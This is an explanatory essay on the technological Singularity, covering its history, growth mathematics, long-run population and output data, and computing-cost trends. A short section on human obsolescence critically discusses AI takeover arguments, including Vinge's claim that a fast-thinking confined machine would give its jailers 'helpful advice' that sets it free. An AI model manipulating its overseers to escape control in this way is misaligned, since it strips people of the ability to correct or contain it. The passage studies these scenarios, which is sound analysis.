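# The technological Singularity: accelerating progress and the claim that humans would become obsolete

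## What the Singularity is supposed to be

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes too fast for people to follow or control. Most accounts attribute this to machines that can design machines better than people can. Each generation would design a better one, so the speed of human thought would no longer limit progress. The word, capitalised when it means this event, comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops having a finite value or a function stops behaving smoothly. Mathematicians, novelists, philosophers and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have used it in different senses. Some have meant that technology would keep speeding up, some that nobody could foresee what came next, and some that intelligence would undergo runaway growth, though many have meant all three.

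### Four statements of the idea

The oldest statement of the idea that later writers cite is one sentence in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memorial article *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a talk with von Neumann, who had died the year before, about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. The acceleration seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam did not date the talk or make clear which of them chose the word "singularity". The passage does not mention intelligent machines, and the sentence before the one about the singularity concerns von Neumann's fear that humanity might lose interest in science altogether.

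Both men knew the phrase's technical meaning. Near an essential singularity, a function takes values arbitrarily close to every number, and it cannot be smoothly extended to the point itself. On the next page Ulam described von Neumann's habit of forecasting politics from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. The metaphor may therefore have had more to do with forecasting becoming impossible than with anything becoming infinite, though one sentence of reported conversation is too little evidence to be sure.

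Machines became part of the idea seven years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), opens with the assertion that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that would far outdo even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people needed to make. Good expected the explosion to change society "in an unimaginable way", and he declined to guess on what principles the later machines would work. His argument explains how machine intelligence would increase but does not specify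 how long each round of design would take, which matters a good deal once the claim is written as an equation.

The name in its present sense comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. That piece compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. In its account of the metaphor, the Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote that at such a singularity "our ability to predict the future would break down".

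Vinge gave a fuller version ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. It described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", brought about by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge listed four ways to create it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected a sharp break by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt hardly faster than natural selection works, but people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such experiments faster still would differ from people roughly as much as people differ from other animals.

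Vinge distinguished his view from those of von Neumann and Good. He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he believed, progress would yield only a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed. Good had made his remark about the last invention conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also offered a more definite test of his prediction than most writers on the subject have. If he was wrong, he wrote, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

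Most readers met the idea through *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. He dated the Singularity to 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to far exceed that of all humans combined. The encyclopaedia article *Technological singularity* quotes him as saying that earlier advances in computing "will not represent the Singularity", because they do not yet profoundly expand human intelligence. Unlike Vinge, who set a new kind of being against humans, Kurzweil expected humans and machines to merge until no distinction remained between them.

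### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, sorted these ideas into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. He gave each school a modest claim and a strong one.

The acceleration claim, which he associated with Kurzweil, starts from the observation that new technology speeds up the development of more technology. More changes in a lifetime now than five hundred years ago, and people who expect the next few decades to resemble the last few will underestimate what is coming. In its strong form, the claim is also that technological change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict when new inventions, including AI, will arrive.

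Vinge's school claims that the future beyond the Singularity is unpredictable. It argues that all social and technical progress so far came from human brains, so a world with better brains would differ in kind from anything people know. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can foresee anything a superhuman mind will do, just as nobody can know where a chess computer such as Deep Blue will move without playing as well as it does. Vinge came close to this in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, kept in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, when he said that things beyond the Singularity are "completely unknowable".

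The explosion claim comes from Good and Yudkowsky. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can raise intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. The strong form borrows the idea of a chain reaction from nuclear physics, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The threshold is sharp. If every improvement led to 0.9 others, the chain would die out after ten improvements in total, while at 1.1 the fiftieth round alone would contain more than a hundred.

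Yudkowsky pointed out that the modest claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, has to deny that the world becomes unpredictable after that. The forecaster also has to deny that progress speeds up once machines do the research, since today's trends came from human researchers working at human speed.

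Any one of the claims could hold while the other two failed. Technology might accelerate for centuries because of growing populations, better schools and larger markets, without any machine ever designing its successor. The conversation Ulam reported is consistent with this. An intelligence explosion might follow a long period of steady or even slowing progress, since Good's argument concerns what happens after a machine passes a threshold and does not depend on any earlier trend. The future might become hard to predict after a few superhuman minds arrived, even if they never built better ones.

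An explosion need not make everything unpredictable either. A weak chess player who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict, with some confidence, who will win. The absolute version of the unpredictability claim also fits badly with what its own supporters recommend. Vinge wrote that people have the freedom to set the initial conditions of the Singularity in ways that make it less hostile to them. That advice makes sense only if people can partly foresee how their earlier actions will affect the outcome. This objection seems to defeat the absolute version but not the modest one.

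In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished three senses of the word, from loosest to strictest. In the loose sense, the Singularity is ever faster change with unpredictable consequences. In the core sense, which Chalmers adopted, it is Good's intelligence explosion. In the strict sense, it is the point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The Extropians, a technological-optimist movement of the 1990s, used the word for the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. Yudkowsky objected that this definition identifies a date without giving any reason to care about it.

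Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three ways AI progress could keep accelerating. In the first, better software is enough. The second also requires better chip designs, and the third requires AI systems to take over chip production too. The delays differ greatly between them, because training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory.

Evidence for one claim may therefore not be evidence for the others. A long record of accelerating output supports the acceleration claim but does not test Good's loop. The use of AI systems to write most of a laboratory's program code is relevant to Good's loop, but it does not show whether the world after such a loop would be intelligible.

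### Exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity

"Accelerating" covers several kinds of growth, and only some of them lead to a singularity in the mathematical sense. One equation separates them:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is the level of technology, by whatever measure, and dA/dt is its growth per year. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly the current level affects further growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(r − 1). The shape of the curve depends on whether r is below, equal to or above 1.

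If r is below 1, A keeps rising forever, but its percentage growth rate falls. If r equals 1, the percentage rate and the doubling time stay constant, so growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the percentage rate rises with A and each doubling takes less time than the last, so growth is super-exponential. In this equation, it is also hyperbolic, meaning that A passes every finite number before a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

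If k is 0.1 a year and A starts at 1, every curve initially grows at 10 per cent a year. With t in years, the solutions are A = (1 + 0.05t)² for r = 0.5, A = e^(0.1t) for r = 1, and A = 1/(1 − 0.05t)² for r = 1.5.

| Year | A if r = 0.5 | A if r = 1 (exponential) | A if r = 1.5 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
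| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 19.9 | 3.98 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 40 | 9 | 55 | no value |

By year 19, the growth rate is about 5 per cent a year for r = 0.5, still 10 per cent for the exponential, and 200 per cent for r = 1.5. The exponential doubles every 6.9 years, while each doubling of the hyperbolic curve takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. The first takes 5.9 years, the next 4.1, then 2.9, then 2.1. Infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, so the curve cannot continue past that point.

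Exponential growth alone therefore never reaches a singularity, and no date on the curve is special. An exponential curve drawn up to the present shows a flat past and a steep "now", and one drawn a century earlier would have had the same shape with a different scale on the axis. People often confuse exponential growth with a singularity, and Vinge himself described the Singularity as "an exponential runaway". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that the Singularity was under way and described the transition as part of one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point.

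Such statements can still make sense if the Singularity means a threshold. An exponential curve may cross a level that matters for other reasons, such as the total brainpower of humanity in Kurzweil's case or the fastest change that a legislature can keep up with. The date then depends on which level someone chooses, and the curve has no special feature at that point.

Super-exponential growth can also fall short of a singularity. Suppose the growth rate starts at 10 per cent a year and rises by one percentage point every year. After 19 years A is about 41, far above the exponential's 6.7, but it remains finite at every later date. Even where a finite-time singularity does exist, it may be far off. With the same k and the same start, A becomes infinite after 10 years if r is 2, after 100 years if r is 1.1, and after 1,000 years if r is 1.01. The cases are hard to tell apart in the early years.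 At year 5 the three curves in the table are at 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78, differences that could easily be lost in any rough measure of technology.

Good's loop doesn't correspond to any particular one of these curves, because he didn't say how long each round would take. Chalmers distinguishes his intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose processor speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are programs running on those processors. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. This is the growth equation with r = 2 and k = 0.25 per year. Chalmers then adds a 10 per cent gain in intelligence per generation, so that within the same four years there are infinitely many generations, and both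 speed and intelligence grow beyond any limit.

Without the speed-up, every machine could design a better one, as Good described, and the result would still not be what anyone would call an explosion. If each machine took two years to design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent, intelligence would increase by about 4.9 per cent a year. This is plain exponential growth, and it comes to a factor of 2.6 after two decades.

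No physical quantity becomes infinite, so an equation with a finite-time singularity must stop describing the world before that date, and it can't be used to predict what happens after it fails. Chalmers grants that physical law forbids the endless version of his example. He replies that human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so a process that ended well short of infinity could still make machines far more intelligent than people. That seems right, but the argument then depends on how high the curve rises before it flattens, and the date of the singularity doesn't help estimate that height.

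### What it would mean for people to become obsolete

Obsolescence also has more than one meaning. Humans would be economically obsolete if production no longer needed their work, politically obsolete if decisions no longer needed to be made by them, and biologically obsolete if civilisation could continue without them. One kind can occur without the others. Pensioners do no paid work but still vote, and the subjects of colonial empires did much of the work but had little say in decisions.

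Good had already anticipated part of this before his better-known paper. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once machines design better machines, people will hand over all the problems of science and technology to them and will no longer need to work. He thought this could lead to utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the matter, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

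Fast progress would not be enough even to end human work. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of employment, until a shrinking elite did all the truly productive work. But an index of technology can rise four-hundredfold while machines still do some tasks badly, and if production depends on those tasks, the people who can do them become more valuable. Human work would disappear only if machines did practically everything that anyone pays for, including services that customers want from a person, and were so cheap and plentiful that hiring people for the rest made no sense. Whether people without work would be poor depends on who owns the machines.

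The classic statement about decisions is Alan Turing's. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing said he thought machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control". The second claim does not follow directly from the first, because greater ability does not by itself confer authority. Ministers, for example, give orders to generals and scientists who know far more than they do. For machines to take control, either people must hand over their decisions and prove unable to take them back, or the machines must have aims of their own and the means to pursue them.

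Vinge offered two arguments for the missing step. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that also set him free. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able, so competition would favour those who built unrestricted machines. Both arguments have some force, but both rely on premises that are not about speed. The first assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the jailers take his advice, and the second that safety does reduce ability and that rivals cannot enforce an agreement.

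Humans would become biologically obsolete only if machines could run mines, power stations and factories, and replace themselves, without human help. Even then, people would be unnecessary but not necessarily extinct. Vinge called physical extinction one possibility among several. The Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then known, attributed the danger to indifference, because AI systems with no ill will might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive. This argument also assumes that the systems' aims leave out human welfare and that nobody can stop them. The Institute itself stressed that the outcome was not settled in advance.

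Vinge repeats a remark by the engineer Eric Drexler that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might simply decide that they no longer need citizens. In this scenario, the machines need no aims of their own, because human rulers do the harm once people have lost their economic value. In Kurzweil's scenario, people gradually become part of the machines, so nobody displaces them. Whether the human species has then ended depends on whether one counts their successors as human, regardless of how fast technology progresses.

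## What the long record of population and output shows

If progress is heading for a finite-time singularity, the record of past growth should be hyperbolic, with each doubling taking less time than the last. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) reported in *Doomsday* that world population had grown this way for two thousand years, and they gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the date on which it would become infinite.

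### The doomsday equation

The three collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out those that seemed to be copies of one another. They then fitted this formula to the rest:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, which is mid-November 2026, the divisor approaches zero and N grows without limit. The formula typically differed from the population estimates by about 7 per cent, and the margin of error on the end date was 5.5 years either way.

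Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people, unlike fruit flies, can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. In the growth equation given earlier, this makes r about 2. The population's growth rate is then 0.99 divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time.

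The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years, von Foerster's formula predicted world population well, and if anything its predictions were too low. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who found the formula more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts. He dates the divergence between predicted and actual population to about 1993. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms puts population still slightly above the predicted level in 1994. After that the formula's predictions became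 far too high, and on 13 November 2026 a little over 8 billion people were alive.

The fit stopped holding when birth rates fell. In what demographers call the demographic transition, a society moves from many births and many early deaths to few of both. Deaths usually fall first, so population grows unusually fast for a while. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) attributes the later fall in births to better child survival, contraception and the move to cities. The economist Oded Galor argues that better technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. World fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, and the UN now expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

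The population growth rate began to fall long before the total dropped below the formula's prediction. The rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, when the formula gave only 1.7, and then declined while the formula's rate kept rising. Growth in the 1960s had put population so far above the curve that the curve took about 25 years to catch up. Throughout that time, a forecaster who checked only the totals would have thought the formula excellent, although the process it described had already ended.

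The paper deserves some credit for its advice to cut the birth rate to about half. The rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), though no world authority arranged the decline.

### More people, more ideas, more food

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer combined two older ideas into a more precise explanation than von Foerster's vague one about coalitions. Thomas Malthus had argued that population grows until income falls back to subsistence, and Simon Kuznets had pointed out that a larger population contains more people who make discoveries. Everyone can use a discovery at once, so its value grows with the number of users, whereas a field can feed only a limited number of people.

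A simplified version shows how these two ideas produce a singularity. Suppose food output is A × P^(2/3), where A is technology and P is population. The exponent is below 1 because land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is then A / P^(1/3). If output per person always returns to subsistence, P must rise as the cube of A, so technology that is 1 per cent better feeds about 3 per cent more people. Suppose also that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, so that the percentage growth of technology is proportional to P. The percentage growth of population is three times as large and therefore also proportional to P. This is hyperbolic growth with r = 2. The exponent of two-thirds was chosen for illustration and affects only the pace.

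Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that Kremer, using data up to 1960, estimated that a population 1 per cent larger had a growth rate about 1.2 per cent higher. The doomsday formula implies a growth rate almost exactly 1 per cent higher.

The demographic transition broke this loop because families no longer had more children as they got richer. More people may still produce more ideas, and more ideas may still produce more output. But population became a poor measure of the process, so later researchers used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

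### One curve or several eras

The economist Robin Hanson made the first long-run study of output in 2000. He modeled output as a series of exponential eras instead of a single accelerating curve. Within each era, output has a roughly fixed doubling time until a faster kind of growth, previously too small to notice, overtakes it. Among foragers, output doubled about once in 200,000 years or more. His later figures, as given in Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, put the doubling time at roughly 900 years after the spread of farming and 15 years since the Second World War.

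Growth within any one of these eras never becomes infinite in a finite time, but each era grows faster than the last. The doubling time fell from 900 years to 15, a factor of 60, and another jump of that size would bring it down to three months. Hanson's extrapolation gave days or weeks. The gap between these answers suggests how little two past transitions can establish about a third. If such jumps continued, with a similar number of doublings in each era, the eras would shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time. David Roodman has pointed out that Hanson's model can therefore lead to a singularity too.

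Roodman, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, returned to the single curve but added chance. In his model, growth at each moment has one part that rises with the size of the economy and a random part that represents plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Each shock also affects later growth, so if an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, everything that depends on the wheel comes later too. His data ran from 10,000 BCE, when he put world output at $1.6 billion a year (4 million people at $400 each), to 2019, when it was $74 trillion.

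In the best fit, the growth rate rose by 0.55 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in output, which corresponds to r = 1.55. In simulations starting from 2019, output reached infinity by 2047 in half the runs, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. Under the model, the probability that output would never explode was about 1 in 10^69, but that figure does not account for the chance that the equation itself is wrong.

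In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman tested this more carefully than most of his predecessors. For each date, he fitted the model to the earlier data only, simulated forward, and checked where the actual figure fell. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 were all low. So the model underestimated the industrial revolution and then overestimated the growth that followed it.

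The fitted model overestimates recent growth. Without its random part, an explosion in 2047 implies growth of 1 / (0.55 × 28) in 2019, or about 6.5 per cent a year. World output had doubled since 2000, which is 3.7 per cent a year. The fitted line also reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require growth of about 11 per cent a year from the 2019 figure.

The predicted date also depends on the data used. With data only up to 2000, Roodman's preferred series gave a median explosion date of 2031, and adding nineteen more years of data moved it to 2047. An alternative output series, compiled by the economist Brad DeLong, gave 2022. When Roodman fitted population alone, the median was 2175, and when he fitted output per person, the typical simulated history had already exploded by 6600 BCE. These results make it hard to treat 2047 as a forecast, though they don't refute acceleration in the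 past.

### The ancient figures

The long curves depend heavily on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He found good evidence that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but almost none that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A single transition from one kind of economy to another fitted the evidence at least as well. When he ran a regression on population up to 1700, he couldn't rule out exponential growth.

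Output figures are not an independent check, because for dates before 1500 Roodman had to fill most gaps in income per person by assuming that it rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows world income per person falling slightly across the Black Death, although historians think average income in Europe rose after it. The population estimates aren't independent of one another either, since authors have mostly copied and adjusted earlier ones.

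A calculation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued with Garfinkel in the forum discussion of the essay, shows how much this matters. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by 13,000. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is not far from the usual estimates. An error of a factor of two or so in one ancient number can remove most of the evidence for acceleration between the first farmers and the Middle Ages.

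Christiano agreed that the data for this period were too noisy, but he disagreed with Garfinkel's conclusion. He thought a single curve with random shocks was a simpler explanation than three separate exponentials, which have more parameters to adjust. He also thought the better data since 1500 clearly showed continuous acceleration. Garfinkel replied that the period since 1500 could be one long transition, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas had given population a boost that might have been a fluke. He also listed ways farming economies differed from modern ones, including their dependence on plants and animals for energy and their near absence of organised research.

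Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Garfinkel asked whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, as in Kremer's model. A singularity requires only that the growth rate keeps rising as some positive power of size, and Roodman's own estimate of that power was about half of Kremer's. The mathematics is correct, but it does not make the data more reliable, and the range from Garfinkel's regression included zero as well as values near Roodman's estimate.

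Roodman had also tried making all his early figures much larger or much smaller, and the median date moved only between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that a general bias in those figures would matter little, but it does less to answer Garfinkel's complaint, because raising or lowering the ancient figures together hardly changes the growth between them. On the evidence so far, it seems secure that growth accelerated over the last twelve thousand years as a whole, but the claim that it did so smoothly before 1500 is close to guesswork. Roodman acknowledged that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that the episodes might all be over.

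### Steady growth in the richest countries

The best modern data pose a different problem for the hyperbolic model. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration, even though the economy became vastly larger. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports 150 years of constant growth for the countries at the technological frontier. World output did accelerate after the Second World War, but a good deal of the acceleration came from poorer countries catching up with richer ones, a source of growth that ends once they have caught up.

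One reply is that 150 or 200 years of steady growth is a short time compared with twelve thousand years. Roodman points out that standard growth models produce a constant rate only because economists usually let technology or population grow at a fixed rate set outside the model. When he let output feed back into every input, the simulated economy nearly always exploded or decayed. Steady growth could therefore be a pause of a century or two in the acceleration. But this period is the best-measured part of the record, and a theory that treats it as an accident needs to explain why it has lasted so long.

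Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, gave a better explanation in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. He noted that in the most plausible models new ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires ever more researchers. If their number grows exponentially, so does income. Growth is hyperbolic only when extra output also leads to extra people. That was roughly the case in farming societies but ended after the demographic transition, so the same theory explains both the ancient acceleration and the steady growth of modern times.

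Higher output no longer leads to more people, and population is heading for a peak. This theory therefore predicts constant or slowing growth, unless something else turns higher output into further growth as additional children once did. Simply extending the old curve does not account for this change.

### Kurzweil's milestones

To support his claim that change accelerates, Ray Kurzweil charted milestones from the origin of life through language, farming and printing to the personal computer. The chart plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line heading towards the present, so the events appear to come ever faster.

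As early as 1947, the French writer François Meyer proposed a law of acceleration based on four upswings in human development, which he dated to 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 0.4 times the one before. If that ratio held forever, infinitely many upswings would occur by about 2200. But adding the printing press, at about 1450, would split the last gap into two, of 350 and 300 years, and break the pattern.

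Theodore Modis, a physicist who had compiled milestone lists of his own, criticised Kurzweil's chart because people who choose milestones pick too many recent ones. They know more about the last century than about the tenth, they can't yet tell which recent inventions will seem minor later, and they treat the telephone, the computer and the internet as equal in importance to the first cells.

The bias alone can produce the straight line. Suppose a writer remembers about five milestones from the last hundred years, five from the nine hundred years before that, and five from the nine thousand before that. The typical gap between milestones is then about 20 years in the first group, 180 in the second and 1,800 in the third. Plotted on Kurzweil's axes, these gaps form a nearly straight line. A writer in 1500 who remembered milestones in the same pattern would have got the same line, ending in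 1500.

Kurzweil answered that lists compiled by other people for other purposes showed much the same pattern. This addresses the suspicion that he chose events to suit his thesis, but not the bias Modis described, because the other compilers were also modern and shared the same view of the past. Population curves are better evidence in this respect, although the early numbers are poor. A census counts people whether or not a later historian finds them important, whereas there is no agreed unit for the size of a milestone.

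### From an old curve to a new cause

Roodman's data contain nothing about AI, though supporters of the Singularity often extend these curves to it. The data come from an economy in which only people had ideas and extra food took about twenty years to become an extra working adult. If AI did set off explosive growth in 2047, the match with his median date would be a coincidence, because the fitted constants contain no information about how fast anyone can build chips or train models.

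The mechanism applies to AI better than the predicted date does. Davidson's account implies that growth could become super-exponential again if output once more produced additional researchers. AI systems might make this possible, because a company can use revenue to buy more computers and run more copies of a program on them, without waiting for a generation to grow up. The historical record gives some support to the idea that such a loop speeds up growth while it lasts. It cannot show whether AI systems can do all of a researcher's work, or whether ideas would get harder to find faster than the number of artificial researchers grew.

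The record does count against the common assumption that the world economy will keep growing at about its present rate because it has done so for as long as anyone remembers. Growth has changed pace at least once, by a large factor, and few people saw it coming. Christiano summarized his conclusion from historical extrapolation as "maybe, maybe not", but still considered that a large change from assuming that the future would resemble the recent past. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Roodman's colleague Holden Karnofsky similarly calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

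Even if the acceleration is real, it does not show how growth will end. Roodman ran a version of his model in which a growing economy also used up natural resources. Output took off much as in the original model, then fell almost to zero when the resources ran out. Shortly before the peak, an observer in that simulated economy with twelve thousand years of excellent data could have fitted a hyperbola to it and predicted an explosion.

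## What technology trends show

World output does not follow one smooth accelerating curve, but some technologies come closer. Computing is the best-known example, and Ray Kurzweil based a general law of progress on it.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil proposed the law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and set it out more fully in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveling off as it nears the limits of its method. A different method then takes over and starts a new S-curve. Computing moved in this way from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year,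 and he later revised the rate to about every two years. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a successor, such as three-dimensional chips, to continue the trend.

The trend accelerates, on this account, because people reinvest the gains. In Kurzweil's two equations, computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. The result is exponential growth, the case r = 1 in the growth equation given earlier. To get faster growth, he added spending on computers, which he assumed also grows exponentially. The percentage growth rate then itself rises exponentially, which he called double exponential growth. The solution he printed is slightly wrong, because its growth rate rises only linearly. In either version, computing power stays finite at every date, and Kurzweil agreed that the Singularity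 involves no mathematical rupture.

Both equations contain debatable assumptions. The first assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much people already know. The second also assumes that spending will keep growing exponentially, and nothing in the model explains why it should.

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He did not show the calculation, but the total comes out roughly right if the rate of progress doubles every decade and each decade is counted at its final rate. The first ten years then bring 20 years' worth of progress, the next ten bring 40, and the last ten bring 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The same method gives his claim of a century of progress in 25 years (20 + 40 + 40, with the last 40 coming from just five years). Counting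 each decade at its starting rate would halve the total, and a smoothly rising rate gives about 14,800.

The unit of progress matters far more than the method of counting. Kurzweil measured the pace by the time between "paradigm shifts", which he thought was halving every decade, so his figure of 20,000 years depends on the kind of milestone list that Modis criticised. Other units give very different answers. If a computer's speed doubles every year for a century, the century brings 100 years' worth of progress measured in doublings, but about 10^30 years' worth measured in added calculations per second. The curve is the same in both cases, so Kurzweil's figure can't be a finding about technology until someone gives a reason to prefer one unit.

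### Two centuries of computing costs

Progress in computing has a natural measure, the cost of a standard calculation. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for more than 200 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. Over that time, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion after inflation. Nordhaus knew of no other good or service that had improved nearly as much.

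Kurzweil plotted computer speed per dollar for 49 machines and found a smooth curve that bent upwards. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2000. The curve for Nordhaus's larger collection of machines has a different shape.

| Period | Annual fall in cost (per cent, continuous rate) | Time for cost to halve |
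|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61 | 1.1 years |

Progress before 1945 was so slow that Nordhaus could not distinguish it from zero in this calculation, though he warned that the early data were crude. The rate then rose sharply, fell for three decades, more than tripled after 1985, and eased again after 1995. This pattern looks more like Hanson's succession of eras than an exponentially rising rate, although the fastest decades came late.

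The timing also only partly fits Kurzweil's explanation. The break in 1945 coincided with a new paradigm, the stored-program electronic computer, but no new paradigm accompanied the speed-up in 1985, which came 14 years after the first microprocessor. Nordhaus remarked that the gains of those decades came from improving an established design. Progress may therefore speed up without a new paradigm, and the effects of a new paradigm may take years to appear.

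The measured rate of improvement depends on the test used, even when there is a natural unit. Nordhaus compared two standard tests on the same 30 personal computers over the same eleven months. One showed an improvement of 24 per cent a year and the other 38 per cent, and he could not find the reason for the difference.

### Does progress come with time or with production?

Computing improves faster than other technologies, but exponential improvement is common. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) examined 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, solar panels and beer. They tested six rules for predicting costs by fitting each one to data up to a past year and comparing its forecasts with later costs.

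Under a generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, named after the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts of the rules tested, but Moore's law came close.

Moore's law, which relates falling cost to time, and Wright's law, which relates it to total production, are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose total production doubles every three years, and each doubling cuts the cost by a fifth. Cost then falls by a fifth every three years, which fits both laws. A follow-up paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found that Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better, and when one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in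 the same direction.

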